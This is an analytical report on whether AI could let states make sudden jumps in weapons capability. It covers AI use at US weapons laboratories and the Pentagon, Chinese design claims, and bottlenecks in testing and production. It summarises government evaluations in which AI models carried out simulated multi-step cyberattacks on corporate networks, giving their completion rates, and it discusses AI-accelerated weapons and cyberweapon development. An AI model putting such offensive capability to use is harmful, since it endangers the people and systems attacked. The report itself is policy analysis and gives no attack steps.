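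Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, takes a calmer view, telling Scientific American that AI is just another way of using computers, which weapons designers have relied on for decades. The projects at Los Alamos and Livermore mostly fit this description so far. Their agents run familiar simulations and search familiar kinds of design with less human labour. Lin's view would be much less convincing if AI began to propose weapons that the laboratories' experts would not have thought of.

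### From intelligence to weapons in hours

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes Open Arsenal, a project to speed up weapons development. The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, describes the project's purpose as "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". The project starts from technical intelligence, which means information about foreign equipment, such as what engineers learn from a captured radar.

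Hours might be enough to write new software for a jammer after an enemy changes its radar signals, but clearly not to build and test a new missile. The slogan therefore probably refers to software, or to the time between receiving intelligence and having a design.

In May 2026 the head of that office told Congress that it had launched all seven of the strategy's main projects. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, reported that AI had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks and that more than 1.2 million people used the department's general AI platform. But he described Open Arsenal only as one of two projects that speed up work by removing barriers between military and intelligence data, and he reported no weapon or design that had come out of it.

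Two other projects in the strategy also relate to development. Swarm Forge is testing semi-autonomous drone swarms, and Ender's Foundry uses simulation to develop new tactics. Stanley also described plans for large computing centres where the department could train its own models on classified data. So there is good evidence that the Pentagon uses AI to fight and do paperwork, but it has published hardly any evidence that AI is developing its weapons.

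### What China has published

Public evidence on China is thinner still. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a September 2025 CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups remained the leading suppliers, but private companies and civilian universities also won many contracts. Generous and colleagues cite the study as evidence of tight integration between China's AI companies and its armed forces. Contract notices are good evidence of who supplies the military, because outsiders can read and count them. However, they do not show how much of a weapon's design an AI system did, and they omit secret purchases.

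The evidence on design work itself is mainly press claims. In 2023 the *South China Morning Post* reported that engineers at a Chinese warship design institute had used AI to lay out a ship's electrical systems in a day, a job that would normally take people nearly a year. In 2025 it reported that a leading designer of Chinese fighter aircraft was using DeepSeek models to help with new aircraft. Both reports relied on what the engineers said about their own work. If the first is accurate, it is an example of the second degree of autonomy on a laborious but familiar task, much like Aires Tide.

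Generous and colleagues call it a reasonable guess that adversaries already use, or will soon use, AI agents on large supercomputers to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of possible military breakthroughs every week. They present no evidence that any country does this, so although the guess may well be true and is worth investigating, it should not count as a finding.

### Civilian AI research as a proxy

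Military figures are missing, but AI companies publish more about how much of their own research AI does, which can serve as a rough substitute. In September 2026, Anthropic rated its model Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, where "leading" still means working under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. The ratings also measure Claude's share of the work rather than its share of the progress, and a model could lead a quarter of the tasks but contribute much less than a quarter of the important ideas.

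In the same month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI relied on its own measurements, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

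An independent study found that AI agents could do the engineering for a research project but still produce poor science. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using a different company's model, had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models have come out since, but the people judging the work had not built the system.

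All these figures are for research on AI, most of which takes place on computers. An agent can change some code, run an experiment and get a score, sometimes within minutes, and it can do this thousands of times. In fusion research, by contrast, Radha and colleagues point out that experiments are expensive and infrequent, measurements are incomplete, and failed experiments often go unpublished, so a model trained on the literature learns mostly from what worked. Weapons researchers face similar problems, as well as secrecy. The company figures are therefore a fair guide to how AI might perform in simulation or in developing cyberweapons, but a poor guide to anything that needs a test range. For cyberweapons, British government tests with simulated attacks offer more direct evidence.

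### Which stages AI performs

The table sorts the main cases by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Work | Evidence | Degree of autonomy | Furthest stage shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial models on Venado | In use, according to Los Alamos and OpenAI | First, possibly higher | Classified |
| Fusion design agents at Los Alamos and Livermore | Demonstrations published by their developers | Second | Simulation |
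| Aires Tide | Two flights reported by NNSA | Second | Testing, for a vehicle that is not a weapon |
| Genesis work on warheads | Announced | Not stated | None |
| Open Arsenal | Launched, with no reported result | Not stated | None |
| Chinese ship and aircraft design | Press claims | First or second | Design |
| AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI | In use, by the companies' own ratings | Second | Software |
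| Open-ended AI research by agents | Independently checked, and rejected | Second | Software |

In the published projects, AI does a large part of the design and simulation when people supply the goal and a reliable simulation. At the idea stage it mainly assists people by searching the literature and suggesting variations on known concepts. People still build prototypes and run physical tests, although AI may help plan them, and the Genesis plans would give it some control over experiments as they run. Its role in production is mostly promised rather than demonstrated, and there is no public case of AI taking a new weapon through to fielding.

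This is a minimum estimate, because the public record leaves out the most important step, the use of AI agents to design weapons. The laboratories that publish papers on fusion capsules also design warheads, and they have similar simulation programs and frontier models on classified machines. Applying the same agents to a weapon would be an obvious extension of the published work. Whether anyone has done this, and whether it produced anything that surprised the designers, is classified.

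## Why might AI research produce jumps and not only faster progress?

If AI only made research faster, a country would get the same weapons in the same order, but sooner, and each would be only a little better than the last. A jump is a single step so large that rivals have no time to respond. Fast progress can look like a jump over a long period. A field that advanced at ten times its old pace for twelve years would end up 108 years ahead of its old trend, which on a long enough chart would resemble one of the large jumps that Grace counted. But the gap would have grown by nine years' worth of progress each year, so a rival who checked annually would have had plenty of chances to notice it.

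Generous and colleagues say defence planning relies on two clocks, one for how fast armed forces build their systems and one for how fast science advances, and they expect AI to put the clocks out of step. Faster progress alone could do that, so explaining jumps also requires a reason why the gains would arrive in large steps. There are at least five possible reasons: searching through huge numbers of ideas, combining distant fields, crossing thresholds, making unaffordable systems cheap, and defeating several defences at once.

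### Searching where answers are cheap to check

Generous and colleagues give an example from code-breaking. Some widely used encryption is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers. Suppose six mathematicians from different fields, each earning $20,000 a month, look for a faster method and come up with one promising idea a year. Their salaries come to $1.4 million a year, and the paper puts the price of one such longshot at perhaps a million dollars. It estimates that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

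At $300 per thousand, an attempt costs 30 cents, so the price of one human idea would buy about 3.3 million machine attempts. The machine would break even if each attempt were about one three-millionth as likely to succeed as the human idea. If the mathematicians' idea had a 1% chance of working, a machine attempt would need only about a 1 in 330 million chance. Such a search could produce a jump because it gives no partial results. Three million attempts might fail before one succeeds, with no sign the day before that success was close.

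The calculation only works if checking an answer costs almost nothing, as when a computer checks a factorisation by multiplying the factors. If every idea, whether from a person or a machine, needs a paid test, the machine's advantage shrinks quickly.

| Cost of testing one idea | Odds a machine attempt needs, compared with the team's idea |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 1 in 3.3 million |
| $100 | 1 in 10,000 |
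| $10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| $1 million | 1 in 2 |
| $10 million | 10 in 11 |

When each test costs $10 million, the machine's ideas have to be nearly as good as the experts', so mass search no longer has an advantage. Generous and colleagues include new ways of detecting undersea vehicles among the problems whose solutions are cheap to check. That seems doubtful, since simulating a detector may be cheap, but only a trial at sea would show that the detector works. Simulations can screen out most of the bad ideas first, but a simulation that wrongly passed one bad idea in ten thousand would still let through about 330 of the 3.3 million, and each of those would need a real test.

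This kind of search has been tried in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. AI models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, in a run that cost roughly $20,000, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000. That is about $44,000 per solution, much less than the cost of six mathematicians' time for a year. But each attempt cost hundreds of dollars, about a thousand times the figure in the Los Alamos example, because the agents worked on each problem for hours rather than trying one quick idea.

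Whether Astra solved a problem also depended more on the problem than on the number of attempts. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but never solved others despite 172 attempts in total. If a model cannot come up with the necessary idea, running it a million times may not help much, and the gains may come mostly when a better model appears.

AI research may have produced a jump of this kind in October 2026, when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs at once. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in that release. This is probably the clearest recent case of AI research results arriving together, though a company can also cause this by holding back months of work and publishing it on one day.

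### Combining distant fields

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a generally believed conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Four mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing conjecture. A single new combination of fields thus led to further results, and specialists in the original problem were badly placed to predict it because the tools came from outside their field.

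Weapons research probably has similar gaps. Generous and colleagues cite a study by Sourati and Evans, which found that important discoveries in materials were more than 50% slower on average when the researchers who knew different parts of the answer were several acquaintances apart. In some cases the delay exceeded a decade. Lockheed's engineers applied Ufimtsev's theory to stealth thirteen years after he published it. Secrecy tends to widen such gaps because it keeps researchers from learning about one another's projects.

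The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of ideas. A thousand concepts form about 500,000 pairs, and ten thousand form about 50 million. No human team could examine that many, but an AI system might. Nearly all the pairs would be useless, so this mechanism also depends on checks that take little effort. Even in mathematics, checking can take a lot of work. The proof about distances was 18 pages long, but the version a computer could check ran to 1.2 million lines.

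### Crossing a threshold

A modest improvement can have a large effect when a task is useful only once it is finished. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, from first contact to full control, that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts.

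A simple model shows why this can happen. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of succeeding at every step and one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is then its chance of completing one step, raised to the 32nd power.

| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 97% | 20 | 38% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

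Reliability per step rises by only a tenth from the top row to the bottom, but the chance of finishing rises about twentyfold. Real attacks don't fit this model exactly, because some steps are much harder than others and an agent can often try again. Under the model, a system averaging 16 steps would finish 22% of the time and one averaging 22 steps would finish 46% of the time, but the actual results were zero and 30%. With about ten attempts per system, luck could explain some of the difference.

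A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in three of ten.

These networks were easy targets. The models started with access to the network, no defenders responded, and the models lost nothing by setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system, and disabling a whole country in a cyber first strike would be far harder. Defenders can also add steps to an attack. In the simple model, doubling the steps to 64 lowers the chance of finishing from 38% to 14% at 97% reliability per step. But the chance rises to 53% if reliability improves to 99%, so extra steps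 may only delay successful attacks.

### Making unaffordable systems cheap

Some military systems are well understood but cost too much for governments to build. A collapse in their cost could be as disruptive as a new invention. In missile defence, for example, if an interceptor costs more than an extra missile, the attacker can overwhelm the defence by building more missiles. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, argued in 1985 that the United States should deploy missile defences only if adding to them cost less than adding the missiles needed to defeat them. The cost of interception could fall for years with little strategic effect before it drops below the cost of adding missiles.

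How much AI could reduce a weapon's cost depends on how much of that cost is expertise. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on an online forum, distinguishes weapons that are expensive because they require expertise from those that are expensive because they require materials and large factories. AI can replace much of the expertise but not the factories. Free expert work would make a system ten times cheaper if expertise were 90% of its cost, but only 10% cheaper if expertise were 10%. The Manhattan Project was closer to the second case because it spent huge sums on factories.

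The essay also predicts that the AI systems themselves will keep getting cheaper, so weaker states and small groups could eventually use them. The argument is reasonable, but most of the essay's examples of new weapons are hypothetical. The closest real case is the Aires Tide test vehicle, though it is unclear how much of the saving came from AI.

Some unaffordable systems may already be partly developed. Generous and colleagues mention that the United States has developed many options it chose not to deploy, and that these would not fail in the same ways as its present nuclear forces. They regard these options as a useful reserve. If other countries have similar reserves, AI could help them finish a system that rivals had stopped worrying about. This would take less time than developing a completely new one because some of the work is already done.

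### Defeating several defences at once

Armed forces often use several defences so that the failure of one is not fatal. A nuclear power might put its weapons on submarines, land-based missiles and bombers. Suppose it takes ten years to replace any one of these, and each has an independent 5% chance of becoming useless in that time. The chance of losing all three is then one in 8,000. If AI raised each risk sixfold, to 30%, the chance of losing all three would rise 216-fold, to 2.7%.

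These percentages are invented, but the same multiplication applies to any similar set of defences. It may understate the problem because it treats the failures as independent, when an AI system that had found a way past one defence might be unusually good at getting past the others.

Generous and colleagues worry that a government might be able to repair one weakness but not several at once, because even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They are also unsure whether any credible change to existing systems would protect against the weaknesses AI might find. They prefer a wide variety of ways to retaliate, but admit that building them could start a destabilising arms race.

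This is the most speculative of the five mechanisms. The attacker would need every advance to work in practice at roughly the same time, and the defender's AI might find some of the weaknesses first. Nobody has published a case in which AI defeated several independent military defences at once.

### Three comparisons with earlier progress

Generous and colleagues try to show that AI has already put scientific progress decades ahead of its earlier pace. They imagine an analyst in 2010 or 2015 who projects the trends of the time in predicting protein structures, simulating weather and discovering materials.

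The protein figures come from a contest held every two years. Accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016, and at that rate would have reached AlphaFold's level only in the 2070s. But AlphaFold reached that level in two steps. The news site AIhub gives the best scores as about 40 in 2016, under 60 in 2018 and 87 on the hardest proteins in 2020. The first AlphaFold produced the 2018 result, and the 2020 version had an entirely different design. Each step would still have taken roughly two decades or more at the old rate of less than one point a year, so this is the strongest of the three comparisons.

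The weather example comes from *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022), which reported that its AI model was about 45,000 times faster than conventional forecasting models, measured by computer time. If computers double in speed every 18 months, that gain would take about 23 years, which is how Generous and colleagues arrive at 2045. However, FourCastNet matched the leading conventional model only up to about three days ahead and was slightly less accurate after that. It also predicted 20 variables, compared with more than 150 in the conventional model.

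McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, explain why such speed comparisons can mislead. A conventional simulation also runs faster if its users accept less accuracy, so a fair comparison needs equal accuracy or equal running time. They found 76 papers that claimed to beat standard methods on fluid problems with machine learning, and judged that 60 of them used a weak method as the comparison. When they repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional methods, the conventional method won seven. Their review covers fluid simulation in general, so it does not give a corrected figure for FourCastNet, but it is a good reason to distrust the 45,000 figure.

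AI weather models have since become more accurate. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared Google DeepMind's FGN model with a leading physics-based system on tropical cyclones in 2025. FGN predicted the storms' locations better for about 90% of the 41 storms scored, but it still underestimated the strongest winds.

Extreme weather tests whether AI can deal with conditions that are rare or absent in its training data. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that AI also forecast record-breaking heat better than numerical models did. They attribute much of the earlier evidence against AI to unsuitable tests. Their result weakens the objection that AI only repeats its data. However, a new record temperature is usually only slightly higher than the old one, while a new kind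 of weapon might be much further from anything in the data. In weather forecasting, AI brought a sudden gain in speed but took several more years to surpass numerical models in accuracy.

The materials example is the weakest. In 2023 a Google DeepMind project predicted nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken researchers more than a century to find at their previous rate of about 2,500 a year. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. All ten compounds they picked at random closely matched known structures, and more than 18,000 on the list contained radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. They also pointed out that a compound becomes a material only when somebody shows that it does something useful. They considered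 the basic approach sound and expected the list to contain some real novelties, but its length is a poor measure of progress.

All three programs were also narrow tools with abundant data. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 known protein structures, and FourCastNet from an hourly reconstruction of the atmosphere since 1979. The materials project used large databases of known and calculated crystals. A weapons programme usually has far less data to learn from, especially if the goal is a new kind of weapon. General models do not need a separate dataset for each problem, so the three comparisons could understate what such models can do. But the best public evidence for this comes from mathematics and software, where results are unusually easy to check.

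### The gradualist objection

Gradualists expect AI to make research faster without many jumps. They argue that new abilities usually appear first in a weak and unreliable form, that several companies and countries are usually close behind the leader, and that any large project contains work that AI does not speed up. General measures of AI ability support this view. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch analysis found that progress sped up by about 90% after April 2024, but this was a change of pace, not a jump.

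An average over many tests can hide a jump in one of them. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

Even smooth progress in AI can have abrupt military effects. Suppose a country keeps ten missile submarines at sea, and a rival must find all of them at once to prevent retaliation. If the rival has an independent 50% chance of finding each one, at least one submarine will almost certainly escape. At 90%, the chance that at least one escapes is still 65%. At 99%, it is below 10%. The improvement from 90% to 99% might be one more step in a long series of engineering gains, but it would leave the country with a deterrent that probably would not survive.

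A gradualist could answer that the owner should have seen the detection rate rising and started to adapt long before it reached 90%. This is a good answer if the rate is public and the owner can adapt quickly, but it is much weaker if the rival keeps the rate secret, or if the improvements happen in simulation and are deployed at sea all at once. But any physical detector would still have to be tested and produced, and those delays could make the change gradual even if the discovery was sudden.

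## How quickly could a new design become a fielded weapon?

A state could use a new cyberweapon within hours of finishing it, but a new missile, submarine or warhead would probably still take years to field, even if AI designed it almost instantly. Much of the disagreement about AI and sudden surprise comes from this gap between design and fielding, because the most dramatic forecasts are about the speed of research, which is only part of the work of producing a weapon.

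### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give one of the most detailed arguments for expecting very fast progress. The paper, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. At ten times the historical pace, the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, instead of six and a half years.

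Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the potential supply of AI research labour grows about 25-fold. This is because each year AI developers can run roughly ten times as many copies of a model of a given ability on the same computers, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it fairly likely that AI will match humanity's total research effort within two decades, and possibly much sooner. Even if growth then slowed to fivefold a year, research effort would rise about ten-million-fold over the following decade.

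Progress grows more slowly than research effort because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for both effects, Forethought estimates that a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, or nearly one doubling a year. The ten-million-fold increase would be enough for more than 300 years of progress.

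AI research itself might speed up even more sharply. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that once AI systems did all AI research, the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half, if past returns to research effort continued and nothing else got in the way. They call the evidence preliminary and are unsure whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent this acceleration. They also warn that even AI that was superhuman at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time.

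MacAskill and Moorhouse answer this objection by arguing that AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and devote the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the most useful experiments. They add that companies would have a strong incentive to build more laboratories. To allow for the remaining delays, they multiply their estimate of the necessary increase in research effort by ten, to about 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million.

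That factor of ten is the weakest step because it assumes that extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments at a fixed rate. If a navy has to spend a year at sea to find out whether a sensor works in winter, a thousand times more thinking may not shorten the trial.

Forethought also points out that overall progress depends on the average across all fields. Mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly while particle physics stood still, and the total might still amount to a century's worth of progress. This argument works for civilisation as a whole but applies less well to a single weapon, which has to get through its own slowest stages, such as testing a rocket motor, even if its software is a century ahead of its time.

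### What the slow stages leave

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described how the slowest part of a job limits the benefit of speeding up the rest. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, applies the same formula to teams of people and AI agents. If a share *p* of the work becomes *N* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

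1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

However large *N* becomes, the total speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

If a weapons programme spent four years on design, three on testing and five on production, even instant design would only cut the total from 12 years to eight, making the programme 1.5 times faster.

| Speed-up in design | Speed-up in testing | Speed-up in production | Total time | Overall speed-up |
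|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 12 years | 1 |
| 100 times | None | None | 8.0 years | 1.5 times |
| 100 times | 3 times | 2 times | 3.5 years | 3.4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 10 times | 10 months | 14 times |

Once design is 100 times faster, making it 1,000 times faster would save only another two weeks, while modest improvements in testing and production would save more than four years. A forecast of how soon AI-designed weapons will arrive therefore depends mostly on test ranges and factories, and AI benchmarks give almost no information about either.

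The result also depends on how the 12 years are divided. If design took eight years and testing and production took two each, the same hundredfold speedup in design would leave about four years. In practice the stages also overlap, because engineers usually revise the design after a failed test, and some of the time a programme counts as testing is spent on redesign. If AI could produce a corrected design overnight, the testing stage would shrink even though each test took as long as before.

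Faster design could also increase the number of programmes instead of shortening each one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* argues similarly that in office work, agents may be more useful for taking on more routine problems than for finishing one hard problem sooner. A country with ten times its present design capacity might start ten programmes in the same year. Each would still take about eight years, but a rival might face ten new weapons at once. However, the programmes would compete for the same test ranges, skilled workers and suppliers, so some would have to wait.

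### How long programmes take now

The imaginary 12-year programme is close to the real American average. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, puts the average expected time from the start of a major programme to its first usable capability at just over 12 years. The 43 programmes that had reached this point took 11 years on average. The 12-year average will probably rise, because it leaves out six programmes so delayed that they have no new delivery date. When a programme reaches first usable capability, usually only some units have the weapon, so fielding it in useful numbers takes longer.

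Large warships and nuclear warheads are among the slowest weapons to field. Even a modest change to a warhead takes about a decade. According to Generous and colleagues, construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. GAO reports that the submarine is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date.

Some of this time is due to the way the Pentagon buys weapons rather than to physics and engineering. GAO criticises the Pentagon for fixing detailed requirements years before anyone has designed the weapon, and then moving through each stage in strict order. A government that felt seriously threatened could drop some of these practices. The Pentagon already has a faster route, meant to take five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, and some programmes left without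 anything the armed forces could field. GAO recommends starting only with mature technology, which would rule out almost any weapon new enough to cause a surprise.

Although software can be copied in seconds, fitting it into an existing military organisation can also take years. The US Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new ground control system for GPS satellites, and in late 2025 its head of acquisition recommended cancelling it. The system had to work with satellites and receivers already in use, and the developers had not dealt with a growing list of problems that users reported.

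Ukraine's drones are at the other extreme. By most accounts, Ukrainian manufacturers and front-line workshops change a drone's radio or software within weeks when Russian jamming defeats it, and bring out new models within months. Production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, grew to more than two million a year from small workshops without conventional factories, according to Epoch AI's report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026).

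This is possible because the drones are cheap and use commercial parts, soldiers test them in combat every day, and a failed model wastes a few hundred dollars. None of these conditions applies to a nuclear submarine. Most of the changes are also small, so the Ukrainian cycle is better evidence of how fast armed forces can improve a known weapon than of how fast they could field a new kind.

| Kind of weapon | Time at present | What would remain slow | Likely benefit from superhuman design |
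|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Hours to months for a self-contained program, but over a decade for some large systems | Access to the target, and integration with existing equipment | Very large |
| Small drones | Weeks for a modification, months for a new model | Parts, and factories for very large numbers | Large |
| Missiles and space systems | Five years as an official goal, often more than ten in practice | Flight tests, launches, special materials and suppliers | Moderate |
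| Nuclear weapons | About ten years for a modest change to a warhead | Specialised plants, and confidence without explosive tests | Small to moderate |
| Weapons based on new physics | No typical figure; under seven years for the atomic bomb, with an enormous wartime effort | Experiments to find out whether the effect exists, then a new industry | Uncertain |

The last column is a rough judgement. Weapons based on new physics are the hardest to judge because the discovery they depend on may not have been made yet. If AI found a usable effect in existing data, that might save decades, but the state would still have to build everything from the first laboratory device onwards.

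### How far simulation can replace testing

If engineers could trust a simulation completely, they would no longer need most of the three years of testing in the imaginary programme. But GAO found that only a few US programmes even test a complete digital prototype of their weapon in a simulated operating environment.

Maintaining the American nuclear stockpile is the longest-running attempt to do without full tests. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and none since. George Miller, a former director of Lawrence Livermore, writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that the country has nonetheless kept its confidence in its weapons. According to Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship*, that confidence once rested on explosions and now rests on simulations that scientists have checked. The laboratories check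 the simulations partly with plutonium experiments in Nevada that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

However, the simulations depend heavily on data from earlier test explosions. During the testing era, weapons designers adjusted some poorly understood quantities in their computer models until the calculations matched the test results. Scientists still check newer programs against records of old tests. Stewardship therefore shows that scientists can use simulation to maintain familiar designs when they have decades of data on those and closely related designs.

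Some specialists doubt even that. *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that some serious problems came to light only in a nuclear test, and that the laboratories need test data to develop and check their programs. The argument concerns ageing and refurbished weapons, but the same doubts would apply more strongly to a fundamentally new weapon, which would be much further from anything in the records. China has carried out only about 45 nuclear tests, so the same AI system would have much less data to work from there, which would put it at a disadvantage unless it could make do with less.

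Simulation errors do more harm when an AI searches through many designs. A system that tries a million designs in simulation and keeps the one with the best score will tend to pick one whose score is inflated by an error, so that design may need more physical testing than one by an experienced engineer.

States sometimes use weapons they haven't fully tested. The United States had never tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, because the design was fairly simple and its designers were confident it would work. A government in a hurry might take a similar risk with an AI design, especially if failure would do it little harm. It would be much more reckless to rely on an untested weapon for a strike that had to destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces at the first attempt.

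Materials that must survive unusual heat or many years of storage are harder to simulate than the aerodynamics of the Aires Tide test vehicle. AI could improve these simulations by learning from each experiment, but someone would still have to run the experiments.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A finished design leaves out much of what the people who build a weapon know. Welders, machinists and test engineers learn from practice how a material behaves, which tolerances matter and what a fault sounds like. Scholars call this tacit knowledge.

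Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this is partly why advanced weapons have become harder to copy. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's new *Dreadnought* within a few years. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, despite espionage and much easier access to information. Their explanation is that weapons have become vastly more complex, so a copier has to master many more components and how they affect one another. In an essay for War on the Rocks, they also cite former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that tacit knowledge can hardly be stolen because it cannot be written down.

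Two cases cannot prove a general rule, and the second has changed since 2019. China has built its J-20 stealth fighter in large numbers, and observers photographed two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft in flight in December 2024. The barrier may only have delayed China by a decade or two. A rival also does not always need an exact copy, since a cheaper weapon that uses the same idea may be good enough.

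Tacit knowledge would delay the first AI-designed weapon but might prolong the lead of the country that built it. An AI system trained mainly on text and simulations would not know what welders know, so its designs might be hard or impossible to make. Once the first country had learned to build the weapon, a rival that stole the design files would still have to learn the same things.

AI could also weaken this barrier. A system that monitored every machine in a factory through cameras and sensors might learn in months what a worker learns in a career, and unlike a worker, it could immediately pass on everything it learned to a second factory. Knowledge stored in an AI system would also be easier to steal. It is still unclear whether AI can learn most industrial skills this way, and the system would need a working factory to learn from.

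### Factories that run themselves

Many people who expect very fast change agree that factories and laboratories are the bottleneck today but think AI would soon remove it. If AI can do all human mental work and robots can do the physical work, robots can build more robots and factories, and a shortage of workers no longer limits production. Forethought calls this an industrial explosion. Based on how fast people build factories and robots today, it estimates that output could double every few years or even every few months. It suggests that doubling times of days or weeks might eventually be possible, since some organisms copy themselves much faster.

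Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more careful estimate, using US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that if machines did all the work and most output went into building more machines, the whole system could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. He assumes no new technology beyond AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. If production doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's production.

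Growth would be slower at first because the economy today has few robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. A weapon designed in the first year or two after such AI arrives would still be built mostly in existing factories.

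Denain and Rivière give lower estimates of robot production for the early years. They suppose that huge demand for robots appears at the end of 2027 and work out how many the world could be making three years later. For humanoid robots, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, compared with about 16,000 in 2025. Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years, though he counts robots of all kinds. The estimates also differ because Denain and Rivière assume human engineers and workers run everything, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Their figures therefore apply to the start of an industrial explosion and don't show that one won't happen.

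Their figures for factories are more relevant to weapons. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually 10 to 12, while most Western countries need two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. The main shortage for humanoid robots would be precision gears for their joints, whose present supply would limit production to about 500,000 robots a year. Production of a new weapon would probably also be limited by shortages of parts that nobody had thought to stockpile.

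Wartime urgency can greatly speed up production. According to Denain and Rivière, American output of fighter aircraft grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, even with huge government spending. A weapon that existing plants can make would therefore benefit from such urgency much sooner than one that needs a new industry.

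An economy can grow very fast even when construction takes years. If a mine takes three years to open, an economy that doubles every year can start eight times as many mines in each three-year round as in the previous one. But the first new mine still takes three years, and for surprise, this delay before the first useful quantity matters more than the growth rate afterwards. Automated factories could shorten the delay by working around the clock and making hundreds of prototypes for engineers to test at the same time, but engineers still could not learn in a month how a component behaves after a year at sea.

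### The ninety-year gap

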